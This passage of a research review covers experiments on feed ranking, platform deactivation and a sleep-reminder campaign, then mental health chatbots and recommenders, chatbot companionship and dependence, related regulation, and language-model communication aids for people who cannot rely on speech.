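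The number of survey respondents fell from 16,823 at the start to 5,700 before the election and 3,739 in January. Treated participants dropped out at about the same rate as the control group, so the comparison is probably fair, but those who remained were people willing to keep a research extension for months. The two bridging rankers began in early September. The other three started in October and reached Facebook only on October 21, about a week before the pre-election survey opened. By the final survey, participants had used the new rankings for only three or four months.

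The most important limit may be the rankers' aims. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, a planning document, lists wellbeing as one of the contest's three target areas, alongside conflict and information. But four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth was designed to improve knowledge of the news but didn't. None was designed to help people sleep, feel less lonely or avoid posts they would later regret reading.

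### What a platform's own rollout might change

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects on polarisation if a platform adopted such a ranking itself. The ranking would then cover phones. People who are less polarised also share less polarising material, so changing the ranking for everyone would improve what each user's friends post. Journalists, politicians and other prolific posters would also have a reason to write more constructively.

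These arguments are plausible, but the factors in the first two could strengthen any effect a ranker has, including the harm to people's experience. The third could also fail if posters learned to game Jigsaw's classifiers, as they might game predicted survey answers.

Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps. MySky already lets users of those apps turn up a constructiveness score. A feed that works on phones would remove one of the experiment's main limits. Whether it changes how people write will depend on how many people use it.

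### Ten days on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a shorter, more concentrated experiment with a similar extension. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and asked them to use it daily and only in a browser. Participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on the feed, far more than those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

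A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence or opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as polarising and made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another for a week. The first group saw 91% fewer polarising posts than its control group, and the second saw 23% more than its own control group.

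People who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party afterwards, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Stray and colleagues compare the 2.1 degrees with their own 1.5, but Piccardi measured the change in feeling toward the other party alone, while they measured the change in the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties. That gap also shrinks when people feel colder toward their own party.

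Mood also changed, but only briefly. In short surveys placed in the feed, people who saw fewer polarising posts rated their anger 5.1 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness 3.7 points lower. They were no calmer or more excited. A survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in the emotions people reported from the past week of social media use. Less anger during 44 minutes of reading is a real benefit, but it was too brief to show up in that survey. A questionnaire like the WHO-5, which covers two weeks, would probably miss it too. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also used surveys in the feed to measure whether reading it made people angry, sad or disgusted. It found no effect, but had only about 2,300 answers.

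Piccardi and colleagues at first found no significant change in time spent or likes. They published the final version of their study in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with the less hostile feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. So a feed that makes people less angry may well reduce engagement, although the reduction in this case was small.

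### How much quitting helps

Trials in which people leave a platform entirely give a sense of scale, because they remove the feed along with everything else. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which academics ran with Meta before the 2020 US election. The trial covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. They paid the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so that everyone took part in a study about deactivation.

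At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Those who had left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of the three answers. Those who had left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better, but this gain was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested. Allcott and colleagues cite a review in which the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 SD, more than four times the Facebook effect.

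If giving up Facebook for six weeks improves mood by only 0.06 SD, changing only how the feed is ranked will probably improve it less on average. If the effect were half as large, a simple comparison would need about 17,000 people in each group to detect it reliably, though fewer if everyone's mood were also measured beforehand.

A better feed could still improve wellbeing more than deactivation did. Someone who quits Facebook also loses their friends' news and the local parents' group, and a better feed could keep those while removing what upsets them. People in the trial also replaced most of their Facebook time, and all of their Instagram time, with other apps, so the trial mainly compared Facebook and Instagram with other phone use rather than with time away from the phone. A larger change in how someone spends the day could have a larger effect.

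The Facebook gain seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram gain from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons. Participants knew how long they had agreed to stay away, which may have influenced their answers. All of them were willing to leave for $25 a week, so the study presumably missed the most devoted users, who would have wanted more money.

Smaller trials have given mixed results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, describes an earlier review in which five of seven trials found a significant fall in depressive symptoms when people cut down on social media or stopped using it. Most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, have run pilots with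 894 people in three countries and plan a worldwide experiment.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A platform can also try to help its users and get the opposite result. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed.

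For a random tenth of users, the platform added a bonus to the ranking scores of these reminder clips between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once one appeared in the user's feed. Over the eight-day campaign, 18.5% of users in the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% in the control group. Luo and colleagues then followed 100,000 users from each group.

Late-night use in the treatment group was 14.75% higher than in the control group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the bonus ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

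According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have watched. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data on whether they would watch it. The reminders produced new data on how these users responded to celebrities, and the system adjusted their feeds accordingly. The bonus unintentionally worked like exploration in a bandit algorithm.

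Several findings support this. After the campaign, the treatment group's feeds contained slightly more games, anime and sports as well as celebrity entertainment. In general, the more often a category had appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's earlier feeds, the more its share grew. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, did not change, and neither did use among people who never opened the app at night.

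The main rival explanation is that the clips worked as advertisements and made people want more celebrity content. If so, people should have become especially likely to watch celebrity-related videos when the app offered them. Instead they became a little more likely to watch nearly everything, which suggests that the system had got better at choosing videos for them. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that friendly celebrities made people like the whole platform more. A test of whether the system learned most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content is also weaker than it looks, because the differences between groups of users were not statistically significant.

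The size of the effect calls for some caution. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the bonus. That percentage is relative to average late-night use across all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. The people who saw the clips already used the app at night, so their use must have risen by a smaller percentage of their own usual level. The increase would still be a large response to one short clip, and the result needs repeating on another platform. The researchers measured app use but not sleep, so they could not say how much sleep anyone lost.

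Even so, the experiment shows why wellbeing features are hard to test. If the team had only counted how many people received the reminder, it would have called the campaign a success. Checking late-night use for a week would have revealed the failure, but the team might still have assumed that ending the campaign would end the harm. Testers need to keep measuring for weeks after removing a feature and check whether the rest of the feed has changed. They could also add a group that sees the feature but whose responses the engineers keep out of the training data. If late-night use rose only among users whose responses were included, the recommender's learning would be the cause.

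Browser-extension experiments have a related weakness. When a participant clicked on a news post that *Add News* had inserted, for example, the platform could use that click to change which posts it sent the next day. The measured effects therefore probably come from both the new ranking and the platform's response to it, and that response might differ if the platform adopted the ranking itself.

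The celebrity clips changed one input to the recommendation system but not its goal. The platform ranked videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, so it learned from the reminders how to hold people's attention better. If its ranking score had also included a penalty for keeping people up after 1 a.m., the same data could have led it to show fewer videos at night.

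## Personalised mental health support

A tool that treats depression has a clearer goal than a social media feed. The user, alone or with a clinician, can decide in advance what it should achieve, such as fewer panic attacks or a return to work. Clinicians already have questionnaires that measure whether symptoms have eased. If the user, an employer or a health plan pays for the tool, its maker also has less reason to hold people's attention for advertisers. Supporters think purpose-built tools therefore avoid most of the dispute over who should define wellbeing.

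A clear goal makes success easier to measure, but it isn't evidence that personalisation helps anyone reach that goal. Developers have personalised recommended exercises, message times and chatbot conversations.

### Recommending exercises and apps

Ginger is a mental health app that most users get through an employer or health plan. It offers coaching by text message, therapy, and a library of more than 200 short activities such as breathing exercises and videos. *Content Recommendation Systems in Web-Based Mental Health Care* (Chaturvedi, Aylward and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that choose activities from the library.

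One algorithm recommends activities based on the answers people give at sign-up about how they feel and which parts of their life this affects. Six coaches marked which answers each activity could help with, and the app turned their marks into numbers. In the paper's example, a three-minute meditation gets 0.72 for "anxious", 0.11 for "depressed", 0.02 for "grieving" and 0.2 for "social life". The app compares these numbers with the user's answers, counted as 1 if ticked and 0 if not, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. The meditation scores 0.95 for someone who ticked only "anxious" and 0.78 for someone who also ticked "depressed".

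The other algorithm picks out the important messages a user has exchanged with a coach and compares them with the activity descriptions using text embeddings, as CTRL-Rec does. Each activity's score comes from the single message it matches best, so one remark about dreading a team meeting can lead the algorithm to recommend an exercise on talking to colleagues.

Chaturvedi and colleagues measured how often 14,018 users finished the activities they opened. The rate was 46.9% for recommendations based on coaching conversations, 42.1% for those based on sign-up answers, and 37.1% for random ones. However, the app did not assign people to the algorithms at random. Users got conversation-based recommendations if they had recently had a coaching conversation of more than 15 messages, and random ones if they had answered "something else" to both sign-up questions. People who talk to a coach at length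 are probably more motivated to finish an exercise, whatever the app recommends. The precision of the top five recommendations was only slightly higher for the conversation-based algorithm (16.9%) than for random choice (16.5%).

The researchers did not measure symptoms. A two-minute breathing exercise is easier to finish than a long reading about grief, so an algorithm tuned to completion could favour short, pleasant content. Ginger doesn't depend on advertising, but its team still judged the recommendations by engagement. Chaturvedi and colleagues call for randomised trials with clinical outcomes.

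An earlier randomised trial did measure wellbeing. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Guided Recommendation Service for a Curated List* (Bidargaddi, Musiat and colleagues, 2017) tested The Toolbox, a website that quizzed young Australians about their goals and recommended matching apps from a list of 46 that professionals and young people had rated. The researchers gave 192 people aged 16 to 25 immediate access and put 195 on a waiting list.

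After four weeks, people with access to the apps scored 0.63 points better on wellbeing than those on the waiting list, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.26 to 3.53. Scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the trial rules out a gain of much more than 0.2 SD. About half the participants did not complete the final survey, and the researchers could not see whether anyone had used the apps. People who logged in to the study site more often did not benefit more. Mood, energy and sleep ratings were steadier from one login to the next in the group with access, but the researchers could not tell whether the apps or the repeated questions were responsible.

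A service that recommends other companies' apps exposes its users to those apps' faults. Bidargaddi and colleagues report that Britain's National Health Service closed a library of approved health apps after researchers found that many sent sensitive data without users' knowledge or gave clinically questionable advice.

### Personalised against standard content

Neither study can show whether personalisation itself helps, because Ginger's comparison was not randomised and the Toolbox trial compared a personalised service with nothing. A better test gives everyone treatment but personalises it for only some. *A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs* covers such studies of internet-based interventions, which are mostly online courses of therapy. Six of the studies personalised the content, for example by choosing modules to suit each patient's symptoms, and five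 of these did not find it better than standard content. In the sixth, patients with anxiety disorders who chose their own modules improved more than those on the standard course. But the patients who chose their modules also chose how often they got guidance and in what form, so the content may not explain the difference.

This modestly supports letting users set the objective, since the only success came when patients made the choice. Online courses for depression and anxiety share many exercises, so personalisation may have little to improve.

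Asking people what they want can also lead some of them to leave. *Personalization Strategies for Increasing Engagement With Digital Mental Health Resources* (Rouvere, Griffith Fillipo and colleagues, 2025) studied 169,647 visitors to the website of the charity Mental Health America who had just filled in a depression questionnaire. Before showing the results, the site asked everyone about their age and background. It also asked a randomly chosen half what they wanted to do next and whether they felt they needed to improve their mental health. These two extra questions raised the share who left at that point from 25% to 27.5%.

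The answers did not make up for the loss. Visitors who got links suited to their stated next step were no more likely to stay than visitors who got generic ones. Links suited to people's age and LGBTQ+ status reduced the odds of leaving by 10%. But the site had chosen its age-based links by their popularity with each age group, and one was titled "I can't get out of bed". Clicking on it suggests that the title sounded familiar, but not that the page helped. Leaving isn't always a failure either, since some visitors may have left to call a doctor.

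### Deciding when to send a message

The timing of a prompt might matter more than its content. A reminder to breathe slowly may help someone waiting outside an interview but is little use to someone asleep. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a health programme that decides, moment by moment, whether and how to prompt a person. Its designers specify when it makes decisions, what information it uses (such as last night's sleep or the latest mood rating) and what it can send. They can write the decision rule themselves or have a contextual bandit algorithm learn it.

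A micro-randomised trial tests these decisions by repeatedly randomising whether each person receives a prompt. An ordinary trial with 400 participants makes 400 random assignments, while an app that decides at random every day for 60 days whether to message each of them makes 24,000. Researchers can compare people's mood after a message with their mood on days without one, and see whether messages work better in the evening or lose their effect by the sixth week. The comparison measures only the short-term effect of a prompt. Messages could improve people's mood for an afternoon without making anyone less depressed by the end of the programme.

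An app that counts only the immediate benefit will also send too many messages. Each one might help a little today, but after three weeks of them the person may mute the app. Designers can deal with this by subtracting a burden penalty from the expected benefit:

$$\text{net value of sending} = b - \lambda n$$

Here *b* is the app's estimate of how much a message would raise tonight's mood rating, compared with sending nothing, *n* is the number of messages the app has sent in the past three days, and λ is the assumed penalty for each of those messages, in mood points.

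In an invented example, a woman rates her mood from 1 to 9 each evening. She has slept badly, and the app estimates that an afternoon message would raise tonight's rating by 0.30, with a standard error of 0.20. The designers set λ at 0.08.

| | After 1 recent message | After 4 recent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Burden penalty | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Net value of sending | 0.22 | −0.02 |
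| Chance that the net value is above zero | 86% | 46% |
| Probability that the app sends the message | 80% | 46% |

The app sends the message with a probability equal to the chance that it is worthwhile, up to a limit of 80%. The limit means the app sometimes sends no message even when one looks helpful, so that it keeps collecting data on what happens without one.

Someone has to choose λ, as with the weights in a ranking score. If λ were 0.02, the net value of another message after four recent ones would be 0.22, and the app would usually send it. Researchers can't tell from tonight's mood rating which λ is right, because the harm from frequent messages appears weeks later, when people stop answering. They can estimate this harm by randomly varying how many messages people get and seeing who is still responding at the end.

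### What StayWell's algorithm learned

In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) tested a similar algorithm, though without an explicit burden penalty, in a trial of 1,121 adults in the United States. Their 60-day programme, StayWell, sends short tips based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. For one group, the algorithm chose each day between six types of tip and no tip, and between three times of day. It was designed to maximise each person's mood ratings, using only that person's data. A second group got randomly chosen tips at random times, and a control group got no tips. All three groups received a daily text asking them to rate their mood.

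| | Tips chosen by the algorithm | Random tips | Mood question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score (scale of 0–24) | 3.14 | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Fall in anxiety score (scale of 0–21) | 2.94 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| Mood questions answered | 74% | 76% | 81% |

The differences in symptoms were not statistically significant, although the difference for anxiety came close (*p* = 0.053). Among people with mild depression, those who received algorithm-chosen tips improved more than those who received random ones, but the researchers looked for this only after a disappointing main result. They suggest that rating one's mood every day may be a treatment in itself. People also tend to sign up for such programmes when they feel especially bad and then recover somewhat anyway. Without a group that received no messages, the trial can't separate these two possible causes of improvement.

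The algorithm may have learned very little. With six types of tip, three times of day and the option of sending nothing, 60 days allow about three tries of each combination per person. The figures show little difference in variety between the algorithm's choices and the random ones, although Arévalo Avalos and colleagues say the algorithm's were more varied. Nobody in either group got more than 18 messages of any one type, and the algorithm sent nothing about as often as random selection did. If it had found that a particular person did best with tips about sleep and exercise, it should have sent that person far more of them. Pooling data from all the participants would have given it more to learn from, as the researchers note.

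StayWell also shows some of the burden the penalty is meant to capture. People who got only the mood question answered it most often. In all three groups, the programme could reply to a rating with a short comment. People who always got a comment answered less often (76%) than those who got one a third of the time (80%).

Missing answers are also a problem for a system that learns from mood ratings. If a tip annoys unhappy people so much that they don't reply, the remaining ratings will look good, and the system may send the tip more often.

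To catch emergencies, StayWell's software searched replies for words such as "kill", "die" and "hurt", and staff checked each alert within 24 hours. Of 20 alerts, 19 were false, set off by phrases like "my back hurts", "skills" and "San Diego". The other came from a participant who said they could just die, in reply to a tip about improving their mood. The lead researcher checked that the person was safe and sent them crisis numbers. The false alarms took staff a little time, but missing an emergency is a bigger risk. A message like "I can't do this any more" contains none of the listed words, and counting alerts can't show how many such messages the software missed.

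Other timing trials have looked more promising. *Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression* (Alsalloum, Dalibalta and Hadijat, 2025) reviews 29 studies and trial records, including tests of Mello, a just-in-time app for repetitive negative thinking. Mello reportedly reduced depression by 0.50 SD and anxiety by 0.61 SD. These figures are for the whole app, so they don't show how much the timing contributed, and the reviewers warn that most studies in the field are small and recruit whoever is easiest to reach. StayWell remains the more direct test because it compared learned choices with random ones.

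### The Therabot trial

A chatbot can adapt each reply to what the person has just said, which is much more personalised than choosing among six types of tip. Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot by training a language model on therapy dialogues written by experts, and ran the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

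Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, depression scores on a scale of 0 to 27 had fallen by 6.13 points in the group given the chatbot Therabot and by 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also fell more with Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions in the Therabot group of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These percentages include improvement that would have happened without Therabot, since the waiting-list group's depression scores fell by more than two-fifths as much over the same four weeks.

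Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compares the results with those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so he is comparing them with results from other studies of other patients. People on a waiting list also know they are getting nothing, which may discourage them, while people given a new tool expect to feel better.

About 100 people used Therabot in the trial, spending an average of six hours with it and sending 260 messages each. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. At the same rate, a service with a million similar users would need about 150,000 safety interventions over a comparable period.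 Therabot showed an emergency button when it detected talk of suicide, but the trial tested it with a clinical team ready to step in. Michael Heinz, who led the study, says that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

### Purpose-built chatbots and ChatGPT

To show whether a chatbot needs to be built for therapy, a trial has to compare it with a general chatbot, not just a waiting list. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with ChatMind, a chatbot that follows a brief therapy focused on finding solutions. They asked 44 people to use ChatMind and 60 to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for three weeks. Another 43 people used neither.

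On one depression scale, scores fell by 0.47 SD with ChatMind and 0.44 SD with ChatGPT, compared with people who used neither. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, general wellbeing or scores on a second depression scale. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and fewer of its users completed all their sessions (39% against 62%). The groups were too small to show that the two are equally good, since the study could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. It also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Still, the results don't support the idea that a specialised design works better, and a general chatbot improves with each new release at no cost to a mental health company.

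Larger reviews find that chatbots help with depression but disagree about anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 SD. In eight trials that measured anxiety, the effect was almost zero (0.03 SD). *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, includes a pooled estimate from 18 trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 SD and anxiety by 0.19 SD. Kuta and colleagues point out that such reviews often mix generative chatbots with older, scripted ones.

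Even 0.26 SD is far more than re-ranking a feed has achieved for wellbeing, which supports the case for purpose-built tools. But the comparison favours chatbots because mental health trials often recruit people with symptoms, who have more room to improve than the average social media user, and many trials compare the chatbot with a waiting list or a self-help book.

The results look even better in a pilot by the company Slingshot AI, which had no comparison group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that depression symptoms among 299 adults fell by 0.93 SD in ten weeks. Some of that improvement may have happened anyway, since StayWell's control group improved by about 0.45 SD with little more than a daily question. Although symptoms fell on average, the paper classed 57.2% of the pilot's participants as not responding.

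Clinicians in the Slingshot pilot confirmed that its automatic safeguards had escalated cases appropriately. Checking those cases shows whether the escalations were justified. To estimate how many crises a system misses, clinicians would also need to read a sample of the conversations it didn't flag.

### Engagement and recovery

Hull and colleagues also found that people who engaged more with the chatbot had better outcomes, but other studies suggest that developers wouldn't necessarily help users by maximising engagement. Logins didn't predict benefit in the Toolbox trial. The StayWell group that answered the most questions improved about as much as the others, and ChatGPT had a higher completion rate than ChatMind but no clear advantage over it.

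A correlation between use and recovery is hard to interpret. People who are already improving may have more energy for exercises. Users may also stop using the tool because they have recovered, or write to it more because they are getting worse. People used Therabot more at times associated with being unwell, including the middle of the night. An app that measured success by how often people return would count users who stopped because they had recovered as failures.

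Paying through an employer or a subscription doesn't remove this temptation. A customer deciding whether to renew a contract may ask how many people used the app, because usage is easier to report than recovery. The customer could instead pay for reductions in symptoms, measured months later among everyone who had used the app, including those who had stopped.

### Loneliness and dependence

Many people use chatbots for company, and the effect can look good or bad depending on how long a study lasts. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a companion chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, although it was lower among chatbot users on most days. The chatbot seems to have given some relief on the day, but a week is too short to show how chatbot use affects friendships.

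*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

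Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. The researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for events during the month, such as a breakup. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out the effect of holidays or the season.

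Even the randomised comparisons need careful interpretation. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, but the expressive voice also kept people talking for longer, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people at equal usage therefore leaves out part of the voice's effect. The advantages of voice also shrank among heavy users.

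*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on dependence because the researchers randomised how warm the chatbot was. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to befriend the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes each weekday. Another 1,506 had only one conversation.

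In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But users of the relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less. Users did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological or social health.

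Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was moderately warm by the trial's measure. A developer who chose the version users found most engaging on the first day would therefore choose one that makes people attached. The participants were ordinary adults completing a research task, so the trial can't show how people in distress would respond.

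Kirk and colleagues also tested personalisation by letting some versions of the chatbot remember earlier conversations. Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Warmth led people to tell the chatbot slightly more about themselves, and emotional conversations led them to tell it much more. A friendly manner therefore gives the operator more sensitive data, and the operator of a general chatbot usually doesn't have a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

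The longest follow-up is less rigorous. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, which the researchers linked to less contact with other people. Alternatively, people who were withdrawing from others may have become less happy and kept using the app. The researchers corrected for the 63% who did not return, but such corrections depend on assumptions about who drops out.

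A tool can try to avoid dependence by encouraging contact with other people. Flourish, an app for students, includes a chatbot that suggests activities such as giving a friend a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. By the end, students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher on a measure of positive feelings, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

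The result is encouraging because the app reduced loneliness without long conversations, with roughly 5 to 20 minutes of use a week. But two of the researchers work for the company and another owns shares in it. The analysis tested around ten outcomes, and none of the differences in how the groups changed over time would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The app also rewards people with badges and streaks, which encourage them to keep using it whether or not they need to.

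### What the law covers

Regulators in the United States and the European Union decide whether software is a medical device largely by what its maker says it is for. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression may need evidence and approval, while one that has similar conversations but is marketed as "support" or "wellness" may not. The maker of Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, chose to treat it as a medical device. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, which reports a 2023 trial of Woebot's scripted and generative versions, notes that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved either version and that neither was available for general use. Kuta and colleagues say many other mental health chatbots are in a regulatory "gray area".

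This approach puts the heaviest requirements on tools that people in distress mostly don't use. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' study had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that such conversations often happen in a chatbot people already use for everyday questions, so they never choose a mental health tool. It also notes that people use digital mental health programmes much less in ordinary life than in trials.

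Some American states now regulate how chatbots interact with users as well as what companies claim about them. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. New York also requires regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. California requires these reminders for children, along with suggestions to take a break.

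Those rules address missed crises more than dependence. A reminder every three hours would not have reached the participants in either four-week trial, who mostly talked for less than ten minutes a day. Neither state requires an operator to show that people who use its chatbot for months end up less lonely or less depressed.

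## Personalised communication aids for people who cannot rely on speech

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) means the tools and methods people use when they cannot rely on speech, from picture boards to apps that read typed text aloud. Many AAC users have cerebral palsy, autism or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control. A communication aid only has to help people say what they want to say, which seems an even clearer goal than a therapy app's. But typing is slow, and making it faster usually means letting software choose some of the words.

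AAC users who type compose about 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in speech (Weinberg, Valencia and colleagues, 2025, *I, Robot?*). At 15 words a minute, a nine-word sentence takes 36 seconds to type, but only about four to say. Some people can type only with their eyes, using a camera that tracks where they look on an on-screen keyboard. They usually manage fewer than ten words a minute (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024, *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*).

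The delay also affects how other people treat users. For *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues interviewed nine adults who use speech-generating devices in meetings. One said meetings often ended before they had finished typing, and that people who don't allow time to type imply that "what I have to say is not worthy". Preparing phrases beforehand helps, but only if the user correctly guesses what others will talk about.

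### From the next word to the whole sentence

Word prediction, the oldest kind of help, uses the last few words and the letters typed so far to suggest likely words for the user to select. In tests of an eye-controlled aid described in *Thrivaad*, spelling "Apple" took 42.69 seconds without prediction and 18.26 seconds with it. The benefit is smaller over a whole conversation, because correct predictions tend to be short and the user must keep stopping to read the options.

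Large language models can use the whole conversation as context, so they can predict a sentence from very little typing. With SpeakFaster, which Cai and colleagues built at Google, the user types only the first letter of each word, such as "ishpitb" for "I saw him play in the bedroom". The system shows the five most likely sentences with those initials, and the user selects one for the device to speak.

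If the right sentence is missing, the user can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the system tries again. Or, if one option is nearly right but ends in "backyard" instead of "bedroom", the user can select that word and see others that begin with *b*. In the worst case, the user can still enter any sentence by spelling every word.

Cai and colleagues first simulated an ideal user who never overlooks a correct option. They measured

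$$\text{keystroke saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{keypresses and selections}}{\text{characters in the sentence}}$$

SpeakFaster saved 65.7% of the actions needed to type a sentence character by character, compared with 48.2% for an ordinary predictive keyboard. At those rates, a 50-character sentence takes about 17 actions with SpeakFaster and 26 with the keyboard. Typing only the initials of the words was enough to produce about two-thirds of sentences when the system used the earlier conversation as context, but only about a third without it.

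The researchers then asked 19 people without disabilities to use the system on a phone. They needed far fewer keystrokes than with the ordinary keyboard, but they weren't reliably faster. On average they sped up by 13% when copying sentences from a script and slowed down by 10% when writing their own. Choosing among the suggested sentences took three to six times as long as the usual gap between keystrokes.

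Saving keystrokes matters more when each one is slow. Suppose abbreviating a sentence saves 15 keystrokes but adds four seconds of reading. At half a second per keystroke, a typical speed on a phone, the user gains 3.5 seconds and could easily lose them working out which initials to type. One of the eye-gaze users in the study took roughly four seconds per keystroke, so he would gain nearly a minute.

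Two men with ALS tested SpeakFaster with their eye-gaze keyboards, one in a laboratory and the other over several days in the field.

| | Usual keyboard (words a minute) | SpeakFaster (words a minute) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory user, scripted sentences | 4.05 | 6.54 | 61% |
| Laboratory user, his own sentences | 4.37 | 6.38 | 46% |
| Field user, his own sentences | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29% |

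The 46% gain was not statistically significant. The field user's comparison is also uneven, because it compares 27 phrases from test conversations with a researcher with six months of typing to relatives and carers. Still, the gains are large for people who type this slowly, though both men still communicated far more slowly than people speak.

The laboratory results also show why developers want to personalise these systems. When the first man asked for alternatives to a wrong word, the word he wanted was among them 58% of the time for scripted sentences but only 21% for his own sentences. The researchers had trained the models on public dialogues, which did not match his vocabulary.

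### Replies built from context and personal records

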